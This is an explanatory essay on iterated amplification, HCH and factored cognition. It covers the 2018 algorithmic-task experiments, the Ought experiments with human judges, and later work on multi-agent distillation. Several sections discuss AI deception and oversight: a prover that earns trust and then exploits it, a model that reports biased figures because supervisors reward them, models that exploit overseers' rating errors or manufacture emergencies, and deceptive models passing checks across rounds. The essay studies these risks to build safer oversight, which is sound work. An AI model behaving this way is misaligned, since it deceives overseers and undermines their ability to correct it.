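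A stronger reply is that a division only has to meet a low standard. Christiano and colleagues count even a wasteful division as good enough for training if it helps a little. This answers the objection that bad divisions are useless, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's. He agrees that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems well, but aligning an AI system would involve a great many subproblems, and a single one that people can't divide could spoil the result. In the tree of 781 copies, 156 have to divide a question. If each has a 99% chance of doing it adequately, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 21%. Asking the same question in several ways can make up for an unlucky division, but it won't help if nobody can divide the question.

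Dai, although sceptical of HCH himself, thought Wentworth had inferred too much from human institutions. He argued that most economic theories attribute the inefficiency of organisations to people wanting different things, whereas copies of Hugh all want the same thing. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

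A shared house during the early pandemic is a clearer example. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and outdoor walks. Then they agreed that anyone could do as they wished if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. They trusted one another completely to report honestly, but charging for risk still saved a lot of argument, because none of them had known how much a particular walk mattered to someone else. Copies of Hugh start out with the same preferences, but after an hour on different parts of a problem they know different things, so they would have this difficulty too. Dai pointed out, though, that a tree with unlimited labour can do a lot of detailed work to overcome it.

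Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, described other ways HCH differs from a company. The copies can use an elaborate procedure for working together that has to be taught only once, whereas a company has to train every employee. The tree also grows so fast that after 100 rounds of training in which each agent may ask two subquestions, the final model approximates a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or more than 10³⁰. Shah expected the approximation to be poor, but a group of that size can use strategies that no company can.

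Wentworth accepted the point about procedures and said that, if it matters so much, people should be testing it on humans now. He didn't accept the point about size, since organisations usually work worse as they grow. Results with a few people, good or bad, give little evidence about a tree of 10³⁰. But almost any scheme could be defended by claiming that everything changes at a size nobody can test, so the appeal to size makes the objection untestable without answering it.

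An engineer who had served on many design teams described ten people designing a better device than any of them could have designed alone. They did this by constantly explaining things to one another until their understandings overlapped heavily. The overlap mattered because sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change the software, and someone had to know about both to see that. He thought the project would collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

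In 2019, Wentworth asked Christiano what he would do if Ought's experiments failed, and Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research. By 2022, according to Wentworth, Christiano had largely done so.

### Knowing what the model knows

To supervise a model that thinks like Ramanujan, HCH needs to know what the model knows, but it doesn't need to think like Ramanujan itself. Christiano calls this property universality. In his terms, one process epistemically dominates another if, once you have heard from the first, learning what the second believes gives you no reason to change your mind. HCH is universal if it dominates the computations it is meant to supervise.

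Suppose a model forecasts passenger numbers for a city. The ticket gates on one line count some people twice when it rains, so the records show 12,000 trips on a rainy day when the true figure is 10,000. The model has learned from years of data to correct for this. But its supervisors trust the records and give high ratings to forecasts that match them, so training also teaches the model to report 12,000. A tree of copies that sees only the records and the report will approve the report. A universal tree would examine the model's workings, find the correction and tell the city that 2,000 of the recorded trips never took place.

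This examination may take a great deal of computation. Christiano assumed that, for some small k, HCH with a budget of k times N could dominate any computation that HCH could simulate with a budget of N. If k is 3, supervising 1,000 hours of work takes 3,000 hours. Dai saw no reason to expect such a modest ratio. To gain the knowledge contained in a Ramanujan-like prover, HCH might have to analyze a tangled program and develop new theory to explain why it works. If the budget needed grew with the square of N, supervising the same 1,000 hours would take a million hours, and no fixed k would be enough for larger models.

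HCH can handle a brilliant, honest prover with less work by relying on its track record. If the prover has made thousands of claims and nearly all have turned out true, HCH can accept the next one without understanding where it came from. People treat Ramanujan's notebooks in much the same way. For results like his, this answers Zhu's objection quite well, because HCH can use the prover's knowledge without sharing its intuition.

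But HCH can't use a good record to distinguish an honest prover from one that tells the truth until people depend on it and then exploits their trust, because both will have made thousands of true claims by the time it matters. To tell them apart, HCH has to know what is happening inside the program, so it again has to do the work of understanding it. A more cautious policy would reject any computation that the tree can't understand within its budget. That could still be useful as a safety filter, but it would reject honest provers like Ramanujan as well as deceptive ones.

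### Learning the prior

Some knowledge comes from more data than anyone can read, so no person has it. A model trained on billions of examples can make good predictions, but it may generalise differently from a person. Shah explains in the Alignment Newsletter that every learning algorithm has something like a prior, a set of built-in assumptions about the data, and that a neural network's is significantly worse than a human's. *Notes on learning the prior* connects this with the risk that capable agents could gain influence by using information that people can't check.

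In 2020 Christiano proposed a method called learning the prior, which aims to combine the data with human expectations. It looks for a set of background notes, Z, that a person finds plausible and that would have helped the person predict the past. People judge how likely the notes are to be true. They also look at single cases and say what they would predict if they took the notes as given. A model learns to imitate these predictions, so that nobody has to go through billions of cases by hand. The best notes are those with the highest value of

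log Prior(Z) + the sum, over all past cases, of log P(y | x, Z),

where x describes a case, y is what happened, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability that the person would have given to y after reading Z.

Suppose a city has raised fares ten times, and ridership fell every time. By coincidence, the timetable had a blue cover in each of those years. A person compares two sets of notes that explain the falls. According to the first, higher fares drive passengers away. The person gives these notes a prior of 0.5 and, assuming they are true, an 80% chance of a fall each time. Their score, before taking logarithms, is 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.054. According to the second, blue covers drive passengers away. These notes fit the past slightly better, at 90% each time, but the person gives them a prior of only one in 10,000, so their score is 0.0001 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.000035. The notes about fares score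 higher by a factor of about 1,500. A network trained on the records alone could have learned to predict ridership from the covers, and nobody would have noticed until the city raised fares in a year when the cover wasn't blue.

Enough evidence can still overrule the prior, so after 73 such cases in a row, the notes about covers would win. Because people can supply predictions for a random sample of the *new* questions, the model that imitates them doesn't have to extrapolate from old questions to unfamiliar ones. The model could still fail badly on rare cases that the sample missed, which Christiano regarded as a separate problem.

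If Z is only a few pages of notes, the method reaches human level only in a narrow sense. Christiano pointed out that its forecasts wouldn't even match those of a person who had spent years practising on the data, because reading an expert's notes doesn't make anyone an expert. He proposed letting Z grow into something like a library, too large for anyone to read. A tree of copies would work out what the library implies for each case by consulting small parts of it. If the library was too large even to write down, another model could produce the parts on request, starting with complex ideas and breaking them into simpler ones until a person could read them.

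This would let people use lessons from data that no human could study, provided those lessons can be put into words and divided. Christiano was excited about the idea but said it might fail for fundamental philosophical reasons. He also thought finding good notes might be much harder than training an ordinary network. Later, in the comments on his own proposal, he sounded less hopeful. A neural network's settings are already a compressed record of what it learned from the data, and notes that work as well as the network might need to look a lot like those settings. For the city, the best available notes on its passengers could be millions of numbers, which Hugh would find no easier to read than the model he started with.

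## Iterated amplification on five algorithmic tasks

In iterated amplification, the model's own answers help produce the answers it learns from next. A model that starts out answering at random might therefore keep learning from its own mistakes. To test this, Christiano and colleagues ran the procedure on five kinds of puzzle that a computer can solve exactly, so they could check the model's answers.

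In this procedure, the expert H divides questions into parts and combines the answers. A model, X, learns to answer questions. A second model, H′, learns to imitate H, because consulting H for every training example would be impractical.

### Thirteen steps through a permutation

One of the tasks is permutation powering. A permutation σ sends each item in a set to an item in the same set and never sends two items to the same place. σ(x) is where x goes in one step, and σ¹³(x) is where it ends up after 13 steps. In an invented example with eight items, σ sends 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 1 and 3 → 5 → 6 → 3.

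H divides a long journey into two journeys of half the length, with one extra step if the number of steps is odd:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

So σ¹³(x) becomes σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))). In turn, σ⁶(x) becomes σ³(σ³(x)), and σ³(x) becomes σ(σ(σ(x))), which is three single steps. H never sees the whole permutation, but it can look up any single step and always gets the right answer.

Suppose someone asks H for σ¹³(1). H asks X for σ⁶(1), and X replies 4. H asks for σ⁶(4), and X replies 7. H then looks up σ(7) and answers 2, which is correct. H did very little, but X had to answer two six-step questions correctly. X could have learned to do that from H, who answers a six-step question by asking X two three-step questions. H can answer three-step questions without help, so H gets them right even at the start, when X's replies are random.

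If a program carried out all these divisions afresh, it would look up 13 single steps, exactly as many as if it had followed the chain from the beginning. Christiano and colleagues say that none of their five decompositions is efficient when used directly in this way. The gain comes from training X to give the final answer at once. To do this, they run four processes side by side:

1. They draw a question at random and have H answer it with X's help. They record the question, each subquestion, each of X's replies and H's final answer.
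2. They train H′ on these records to predict which subquestions H would ask and what H would answer.
3. They draw many more questions and have H′ answer them with X's help, keeping only each question and its final answer.
4. They train X to give those final answers directly.

H′ has to keep learning throughout, because X's replies change. Early on, H mostly gets useless replies, and if they are inconsistent or don't determine an answer, H answers "?". Later the replies are mostly right and H can use them. An H′ trained only on the early records wouldn't have learned to use good replies. To keep the process steady, the researchers also had H′ get its replies from a running average of X's recent versions rather than from the latest one.

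The choice of practice questions matters too. If every question concerned journeys of 32 to 63 steps, X would never practise the six-step questions that H needs answered. The researchers therefore picked the number of binary digits in the exponent at random, from two to six, so that journeys of two or three steps came up as often as journeys of 32 to 63 steps. They could do this easily because they knew every subquestion H could ask. Someone training a model on real questions would have to predict which subquestions people will ask.

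### Improvement without a winner

AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play the board game Go, learns in a similar way. From the current position, it predicts which move it will end up choosing and which player will win. Before each move, it uses both predictions to guide a search of 1,600 steps through possible continuations. The search usually finds a better move than the program's first guess, so training adjusts the guess towards the result of the search. Better guesses then make the next search more effective. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano treats the search as an amplification of the guess, and training as a way to get the same moves without the computation the search requires.

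However, a commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that the result of a Go game keeps the program's predictions tied to reality. Even a simulated game between two players making random moves has a winner, and the program can learn from that. X has no comparable result to learn from. Another participant conceded that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general, and said that this was part of the motivation for the experiments.

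X's training signal comes from the single steps that H looks up and from H's rule for combining answers. If X gets all three-step questions right, H's rule gives correct answers to six-step questions, X learns those, and so on up to 63 steps. X can therefore learn that σ¹³(1) is 2 without being given the answer. On questions with no agreed answer, such as how much a cheaper transit line is worth, H's way of using the subanswers would set the standard. Christiano and colleagues keep a person in the process because the goal is only implicit in how that person divides questions and combines answers.

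The most interesting example is the puzzle that asks for the shortest route through a network. H has to say which point comes first on the route from x to y, and starts by asking X. Repeating X's reply would teach X nothing, so H also gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking one of x's neighbours at random. H checks that both candidates are next to x. If they are, H asks X how far each is from y and returns the closer one. A random neighbour can therefore replace a worse suggestion, and X learns the improved answer. The comparison relies on X's estimates of distance, which are poor at first. They also improve, because H can look up whether two points are neighbours and so always gets a distance of one right.

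Yudkowsky thought that learning Go depended more on knowing who won each game than Christiano's comparison suggested. He imagined a network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs. Developers train a copy to jump straight to the state the network reaches after 100 rounds, run the copy for longer, and repeat. If the original network could never pass a certain level, however long it ran, this procedure won't pass it either. Without game results to check against, nothing in the procedure shows that progress has stopped. Christiano accepted that amplification has this limit. Permutation powering avoids it because H's rule is correct for journeys of any length.

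### What the five tasks showed

The puzzles grew during training from eight items to 64. In each, X received a set of facts and then questions about them.

| Task | What X has to answer | How H divides the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k steps? | Take two journeys of half the length, plus a step if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Look up the definition, ask for the two values in it and look up the result | 6,000 |
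| Union find | What label belongs to the group that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled point, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y? | Ask for the first point on the route, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all strings matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Put 0 and then 1 in place of the first star, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

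For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers. Models trained with iterated amplification learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than with direct training. The researchers didn't expect iterated amplification to be faster, since direct training used the right answers from the start. Coming close was enough, because the method is meant for tasks where nobody has the right answers.

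Ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while iterated amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H. If a person did H's work, iterated amplification would therefore take far less human work. X still trained on a huge number of examples, but H′ and X produced them. So few calls to H were enough because it is much easier to learn to divide a journey in half than to take 63 steps at once. The researchers expect the same to hold for realistic tasks, but with many more calls to H, since H′ might have to be a good language model just to predict what a person would ask.

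The method used about twice as much computation per question. The computer ran X and H′ three to ten times each to produce one training answer, then trained on that answer about ten times before discarding it, so producing the answers took about as much computation as learning from them. Most of the computation in these puzzles goes into processing the facts, so X processed them once per puzzle and then answered many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

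H was a program the researchers wrote by hand. As Christiano and colleagues say, the experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether people can divide real questions. They also don't show that a model could learn the messy ways people would divide them. They do show that a model can learn from a target that keeps changing, without an outside reward, when the decomposition is correct. This result is useful because if training had collapsed even with a perfect H, it would have been hard to hope for better results with people.

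### How errors grow from level to level

Errors can grow quickly when answers depend on other answers. Suppose X is right 98% of the time on the smallest questions, every larger question needs two correct subanswers, errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Answers one level up are then right about 96% of the time (0.98²), and answers at the next three levels are right about 92%, 85% and 72% of the time. An answer at the fifth level depends on 32 of the smallest answers, which are all correct with probability 0.98³², or about 52%. If each newly trained model also gets 2% of its teacher's correct answers wrong, that figure falls to about 28%.

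H often can't tell that X has made a mistake. In the eight-item example, suppose X replies that σ⁶(1) is 3 instead of 4. H then asks for σ⁶(3), and X correctly replies 3. H looks up σ(3) and answers 5. This answer is wrong because of X's first reply, but H has no reason to write "?". In the shortest-path task, H can catch some errors. If X suggests a first point that isn't next to x, H notices when working out the distance and answers "?". But H doesn't notice if X suggests a neighbour of x that isn't on a shortest path.

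Retraining changes the calculation because it raises X's accuracy on small questions above 98%. All the levels train together. H answers two-step and three-step questions from looked-up facts alone, so the training answers for these soon become perfect, and X keeps improving at them. The training answers one level up then improve too, and so on. If X reaches 99.9% on the smallest questions, accuracy after the same five levels is about 97% instead of 52%. Measurements on permutation powering are consistent with this. With X's help, H′ was only slightly less accurate on questions one level up than X was on the level below.

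Once trained, X also answers questions in one step. It computes σ⁶³(1), for example, without calling 32 copies of itself, so any errors it has come from training and don't multiply again when it answers.

In principle, X could become more accurate than its teacher. If 4% of the training answers are wrong at random, the most likely answer is still the right one, and a model that learns the underlying pattern will give it. But in the experiments, X was always less accurate than the combination it was imitating. So the success on long journeys came from answering the small questions almost perfectly. That may not be possible in a real task such as judging whether a paragraph is misleading, where a person has no table of correct answers to look up.

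More training also can't remove an error in H's rule. If the programmer forgets the extra step for odd numbers, H computes σ¹³ as σ⁶ applied twice, σ⁶ as σ³ applied twice, and σ³ as σ applied twice, which gives σ⁸. In general, H would replace the exponent with the largest power of two that fits into it, so σ⁶³ would become σ³². X could learn these wrong answers perfectly. The researchers made the puzzles larger whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Those answers came from H′ and X, so a model trained on the faulty rule would also have moved up to larger puzzles. The researchers would have noticed the fault only by comparing X's answers with the true ones, which they had for the puzzles but wouldn't have for the questions the method is meant for.

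### Whether the trained model keeps good intentions

H was a program without intentions, so these experiments couldn't show whether X would inherit any. When H is a person, whether X inherits that person's intentions becomes the main safety question. The amplified process may be honest and careful because the person coordinating it is, but X, which is trained to imitate that process, might give nearly all the same answers for other reasons.

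Cotra argues that a model trained by iterated amplification can inherit a well-meaning assistant's intentions. Developers begin with a model that imitates such an assistant. In the amplified process, each copy of the model still makes each decision as the assistant would, and a person decides what to do with the results, so there is reason to hope that the whole process behaves well. Developers then train the next model only to reproduce what this process does. Cotra distinguishes this narrow training from training that rewards a model for outcomes, which can lead it to find powerful new strategies that nobody wanted. If the narrow training introduces no new behaviour, the next model is as well-meaning as the process it copied, and the same argument applies to the next round.

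The argument needs every round to succeed, and Christiano never wanted to rely on repeated imitation alone.

Yudkowsky's objection starts from the advantage of exact imitation. A model that was an exact copy of a trustworthy person would have that person's intentions and no others. He valued this idea highly because training by results doesn't ensure the same thing. If developers ask for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, they can easily check that it solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as making the computer's memory send out phone signals.

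But real imitation is inexact, and Yudkowsky's trust in a copy depends on how it differs from the original. He would trust a copy that was just like Christiano but slightly less intelligent. He wouldn't trust one merely because people couldn't tell it from Christiano in conversation, since it could still differ in any way they don't notice. He expected training to produce models that match the target on typical inputs and behave strangely on some others. Image classifiers already behave strangely when someone alters a picture in ways a person would barely see.

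Yudkowsky also thought that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outdoing them. Building a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is easier than building one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. Similarly, a person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A system that could imitate a person in every detail, including their goodness under strange conditions, would already have to be very powerful, and developers would need some other reason to trust it. He expected other kinds of dangerous AI systems to arrive years before imitations this accurate.

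Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, and explain where they think each goes wrong. Two of the arguments come from Yudkowsky, one from Christiano himself and one from Hubinger and colleagues. If Cohen and Hutter are right, the first round of iterated amplification, where the model imitates a human, is fairly safe. Their conclusion applies less directly to later rounds, where the model imitates a human together with many copies of an earlier model. Extending it to those rounds would also require showing that this combination is safe to imitate.

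### Checking the model after every round

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that perfect imitation isn't plausible and that the scheme can't depend on it. His answer was continued oversight, in which the amplified process from the previous round examines each new model. Zhu, setting out Christiano's views, described progress as two steps forward and one step back, because amplification produces a process much more capable than the old model, and the new model's capability falls somewhere between the two. The overseer should therefore be able to understand what the new model is doing, even though no person could do so alone.

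A full examination takes a lot of work, so the overseer examines only a random sample of answers and gives the model a very low score if it finds deception. Suppose a deceptive answer gains one point of reward and the overseer examines one answer in 100. With a penalty of 200 points, deception loses reward on average as long as the examination detects it more than half the time. A larger penalty could make up for fewer examinations or a lower rate of detection. But no penalty discourages a kind of deception that the overseer can't recognise.

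*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes what such oversight involves when X learns only by imitation. The overseer uses tools to look inside X and searches for inputs that would make it misbehave. The overseer is always at least as capable as the process X was trained to imitate. X may still become stronger than that process by finding a more compact way of doing the same work, and Hubinger thinks it has to if the method is to be practical. Even an overseer stronger than X might miss a well-hidden deception, because hiding one may be easier than finding it.

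To avoid this problem, Hubinger suggests checking for something simpler than deception, which is whether the model is myopic. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and not by the answer's consequences. A model that chooses answers for their consequences could go wrong in subtle ways, such as giving a person simpler and less useful answers than it could because they make the person's next move easier to predict. Another option is to include the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe in training, so that training pushes the estimate down. However, a model can lower that estimate by becoming better at looking safe to this overseer, as well as by becoming safer.

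In a discussion of Christiano's scheme, a commenter found a gap in the argument that each round's oversight keeps the next model safe. Training makes the overseer good at its tasks on average, but it could still fail on the one model that matters. Christiano's side answered that checking the current model would make up about half of the overseer's training tasks, so an overseer that was bad at it couldn't be good on average. The overseer would also practise on each new version as it appeared. The commenter questioned whether a check that works most of the time is enough. If it works in 99% of rounds and there are more than 100 rounds, a harmful model could still get through in one of them.

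This seems the weakest point in the case for distillation. Ordinary errors can cancel out or be corrected later, but one round that produces a deceptive model could corrupt all the later ones, because that model helps train its successor. Christiano hoped to deal with this by giving models a wide safety margin, so that they avoid anything irreversible even when they are otherwise mistaken. He thought there was more than a one in three chance that methods for making AI safe will keep working as AI grows, without much extra work each time. He estimated that Yudkowsky was over 90% sure they wouldn't. He also told Yudkowsky he would largely give up hope if someone convinced him that either overseeing a model's reasoning or training it to be reliable was impossible.

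A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* guessed how much longer developers would need to build a system this way if they used only training methods that people could trust to be safe. He gave a 10% chance that it would take at most five times as long and a 30% chance of at most ten times as long. Christiano thought a scheme that ran even ten times slower than its competitors would almost certainly fail, because others would build the less safe system first. Nobody had measurements to support either figure.

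### Imitating answers or earning approval

In the puzzle experiments, X learned to imitate the answers that H′ and X had worked out together. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications, developers would instead have the amplified process rate X's answers and train X to produce answers with high ratings. A commenter on Cotra's summary thought that the imitation version was safe and the ratings version was not, and asked for separate names so that people would stop confusing them.

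Imitating the overseer and searching for answers it rates highly lead to different results when the overseer makes mistakes. Suppose the overseer rates reports from 1 to 5 and gives an honest report a 4, but about one possible report in 10,000 is wrong and persuasive enough to get a 5. A model that imitates the overseer's own reports will rarely write one of these, but a model that considers a million possible reports will find about 100 of them, all rated above the honest report. The better a model is at finding highly rated answers, the more often it will exploit the overseer's mistakes.

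Ratings can also encourage a model to create problems. If an overseer gives points for each sensible action, a model can gain more points by causing situations that call for sensible actions. Another commenter compared this to a villain who threatens the public to be seen saving it. The suggested fix was to reward each step for how much it improves matters, V(s₁) − V(s₀), where V(s) is how good a person thinks situation s is. Causing an emergency would then lose as many points as ending it gains. Over a series of steps, though, these differences add up to V at the end minus V at the beginning, so the model is again rewarded for reaching whatever final situation a person would rate highest. Christiano's side replied that this was fine over short periods. Short periods limit the damage because a model planning one email has fewer ways to arrange a misleading outcome than one planning a year's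 work.

A model that only copies can't find better answers than the overseer's, and it may use much of its capacity to reproduce the overseer's phrasing. In Christiano's full proposal, as Zhu describes it, imitation mainly gets each new model started. Most of the assurance comes from rating the model's answers and asking how it reached them. Anyone drawn to iterated amplification because the model only imitates well-meaning people therefore has a simpler scheme in mind.

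Google DeepMind has since adopted the aim of strengthening oversight without committing to imitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out its plans, describes amplified oversight as systematically reducing questions that are too hard to supervise to ones that people can hopefully supervise. The resulting judgement should be as good as if a person understood all the reasons for the model's output and could think about them without limit. Using that judgement to train a model that behaves well is a separate problem. This separation is sensible, because even a perfect overseer doesn't guarantee that the trained model's goals will match what the overseer approves of.

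### Training one language model on the work of several

Since 2025, several research teams have trained a single language model to do the work of a group of models. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that search for information and write reports, calls this multi-agent distillation. The group may include separate models for planning, using tools such as a search engine, and checking results. One project the survey describes, Chain-of-Agents, collected records of such a group at work, removed the trivial and incorrect ones in four stages, and trained a single model on the remaining 16,433.

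Removing the incorrect records requires some way to tell which they are. *AgentArk* (2026) likewise uses records of groups that reached the right answer. In one of its three methods, the single model learns to reproduce both the group's reasoning, r, and its final answer, y\*, to a problem x. Training raises

log P(r | x) + log P(y\* | r, x),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a text. X in the 2018 experiments learned only final answers and could reach them in any way that worked. A model trained on the reasoning as well gives a reader more to examine, but its designers are no longer free to let it find a shorter route.

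*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) has several agents answer a mathematics or multiple-choice question, read one another's solutions and update their own. *MAD-OPD* (2026) describes a similar exchange between two teacher models that write code or choose which software tools to use. Each teacher first answers alone and then sees both answers, with a reminder that it doesn't have to agree. The exchange provides the training signal for a smaller student model. In both papers every agent receives the whole question, so the experiments test whether a model can learn from a discussion, but not whether it can learn from helpers who each saw only part of the question.

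*MAD-OPD* also uses on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts the task and the teacher supervises whatever situations the student gets into. A student that only imitates a fixed collection of good examples never sees how the teacher would recover from the student's mistakes, so one wrong turn puts it in a situation the examples don't cover. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which applies the method to models that work as a group, explains that on-policy distillation removes this mismatch between the examples and what the student encounters. In 2018, H′ also needed training on current situations, because it had to learn how H responds to the replies X was giving at the time. The method should make a copy more reliable in situations that come up during training, but Yudkowsky was worried about situations outside training.

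Most of these projects measure success by correct answers, so they test whether one model can acquire a group's ability. To find out whether it also acquires the group's good intentions, researchers would need cases where good behaviour doesn't improve the score. For example, a group of models might refuse to get the right answer by opening a file it has no permission to read. Researchers could train a single model on the group's final answers alone and then see whether it opens the file.

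## Experiments in which people worked on parts of a task

A program divided the questions in the 2018 puzzles, so the results couldn't show whether people can do hard work in small pieces. Ought began testing that the same year.

### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay for programmers. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the shared notes and code to someone who had seen none of it before. Buck Shlegeris, who had helped to write the paper on the five puzzles, suggested the idea, and Ben Goldhaber ran the project. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that sets mathematical puzzles to be solved with short programs and checks the answers automatically. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

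A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem, so nobody in the relay could expect to finish one in a single turn. The 103 programmers who volunteered worked for a total of 48 hours, started 40 problems and solved four.

Fifteen of the 40 problems never had more than five players, which is too few to expect much. On average, though, a problem got about 72 minutes of work, and one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. At that rate, people working alone could have solved all 40 in a total of 13 to 60 hours.

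The longest chain had 41 players, who had to count the pandigital step numbers below 10⁴⁰. In a step number, neighbouring digits always differ by one, as in 3234, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. A program can count these by building numbers digit by digit while recording which digits have been used. One line of the relay's code failed to record the first digit, so the program would have rejected 9876543210, because its only 9 comes first.

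The players worked in a chain for nearly seven hours and made a lot of progress, but the faulty line was still there at the end and was probably why they didn't get the answer. To find it by reading, a player had to understand both the problem and a fairly large program, and ten minutes wasn't long enough.

Running the program on ten-digit numbers alone would have exposed the fault. Only one qualifies, the number above, because its reverse starts with a zero and so doesn't count. The faulty program would have found none. Anyone could run this test in a minute without reading the code, but a player first has to think of it and write it down as a job for the next player.

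Handovers worked best when the previous player had left a small, self-contained job. One participant recalled a problem that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. In other cases, the same participant opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole turn reading. Players began to mark their notes with square brackets and crossed-out text to show later players what to skip. On one problem about prime numbers, several players spent their turns just tidying the notes and listing what to do next.

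The relay went well when somebody divided the remaining work into self-contained pieces. Doing this requires some understanding of the whole problem, which is why Wentworth expected good divisions to be hard to find. A reader of the results suggested having one player in every few only organise the notes, and players on at least one problem had already written down the same idea.

Goldhaber and his co-author, Owain Evans, concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. They hadn't run a proper comparison, and players might have developed better strategies with practice. When Goldhaber was later asked what the relay had taught him about factored cognition, he said it was clearly hard for the groups, but he couldn't tell whether that was because of the problems, the teams or the software.

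This caution seems right. The relay also differs from a tree of helpers. Players could read the original problem and everything written so far, which made their work easier than that of a helper who sees only one subquestion. But they had to work one after another and couldn't ask anyone questions, which made it harder. On the unsolved problem where players came closest, their answer was off by 0.00000001, and asking an earlier player one question might have settled it.

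### From dividing the work to dividing the checking

In 2019 Ought ran experiments using Mosaic, software that shows each person one subquestion and hides the rest of the tree. At first, participants divided a task and combined the results. From March onwards, they divided the job of checking someone else's answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the change with the task of finding the nouns in a sentence. Participants would originally have listed the nouns themselves, but after the change they would choose the better of two proposed answers, "dog" and "cat".

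Part of the reason was practical, since dividing any interesting task produced enormous trees. Ought also saw little point in rebuilding an expert's answer from small pieces if the expert could give it and others could check it. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku. And a model in training can rarely copy a demonstration exactly, so its developers need some way to indicate which departures from it matter, and a choice between two answers provides one.

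A model trained on such choices may learn to exploit the judges' mistakes, as could happen with the overseer who rates reports. Ought therefore tested its judges against someone trying to fool them.

A judge had to decide what a critic on the music website Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters (roughly 100 words). Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong one. Neither could invent a quotation or lie about where it appeared in the review. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing an answer. The experts again gave one honest and one dishonest answer to each question, and a different judge with the same limits chose between them.

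These trees were large too. If every judge asks six questions, a tree with three levels below the top needs 259 judges. One tree still had no verdict after more than two months, although 22 people had completed or started 195 assignments on its 42 subquestions. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else, so the same tree would need only four judges. This relies on the honest expert knowing which branch contains the decisive mistake, and later research on obfuscated arguments gave reason to doubt that the expert would know.

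Ought made the experiment a game, hoping participants would discover good ways to question the experts. More than 60 people together spent over 150 hours a week on it, but many of their strategies suited only the rules of this game or the style of album reviews. Christiano and Saunders proposed always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use, and then following it. Saunders also proposed having each expert write out a complete argument in advance, so judges could check it piece by piece. Ought thought these ideas were promising but not sufficient, and said it hadn't yet shown that this kind of checking works reliably.

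### One step of an argument about a film

Ought (2020) then tested whether judges could check a finished argument if each of them saw only one step. An expert read a film review from Roger Ebert's website and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert argued for the claim whether or not it was true. In the larger arguments, a few smaller claims supported the main one, and short quotations from the review supported each smaller claim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

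Some judges saw a smaller claim with its quotations and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. Others saw the main claim and the smaller ones, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the smaller ones were true. None of the judges read the full review. An argument passed only if every step passed, so judges could reject a false claim by finding one bad step.

Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, each about four steps long, and collected 2,722 judgments on them and on simpler versions of them. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, getting 20 of 51 right. With the best way of combining the judgments, the step-by-step check accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. This is evidence that people can catch a false claim without seeing the text or the rest of the argument.

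But Ought chose that way of combining the judgments after seeing the results. In effect, this rule rejected an argument if any judge gave any of its steps less than a 23% chance. Under a different rule, in which the median judge had to give every step more than 75%, only a quarter of the true claims passed, and two in five of the claims that passed were false.

The rule mattered so much because judges who saw the same step disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims, so averaging would have let more false claims through.

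Listening to the most sceptical judge solves that problem, but it also lets one judge's mistake sink a sound argument. Each of the larger arguments received about 32 judgments. If judges misread one sound step in 20 and give it a very low estimate, about 81% of sound arguments that size would fail. Ought expected larger trees to give better results, but a larger tree also gives more people a chance to reject a good argument by accident.

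### Why false claims got through

Ought examined the errors under a middling rule, which accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. For eight of the nine false claims, judges had not noticed that a necessary piece of evidence was missing.

One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were that the review emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and expressed excitement that the film was spreading despite the ban. All of these could be true even if the main claim was false. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges had enough information to notice the gap but missed it. The second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations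 from the review, and a quotation can't show that something is missing from the argument.

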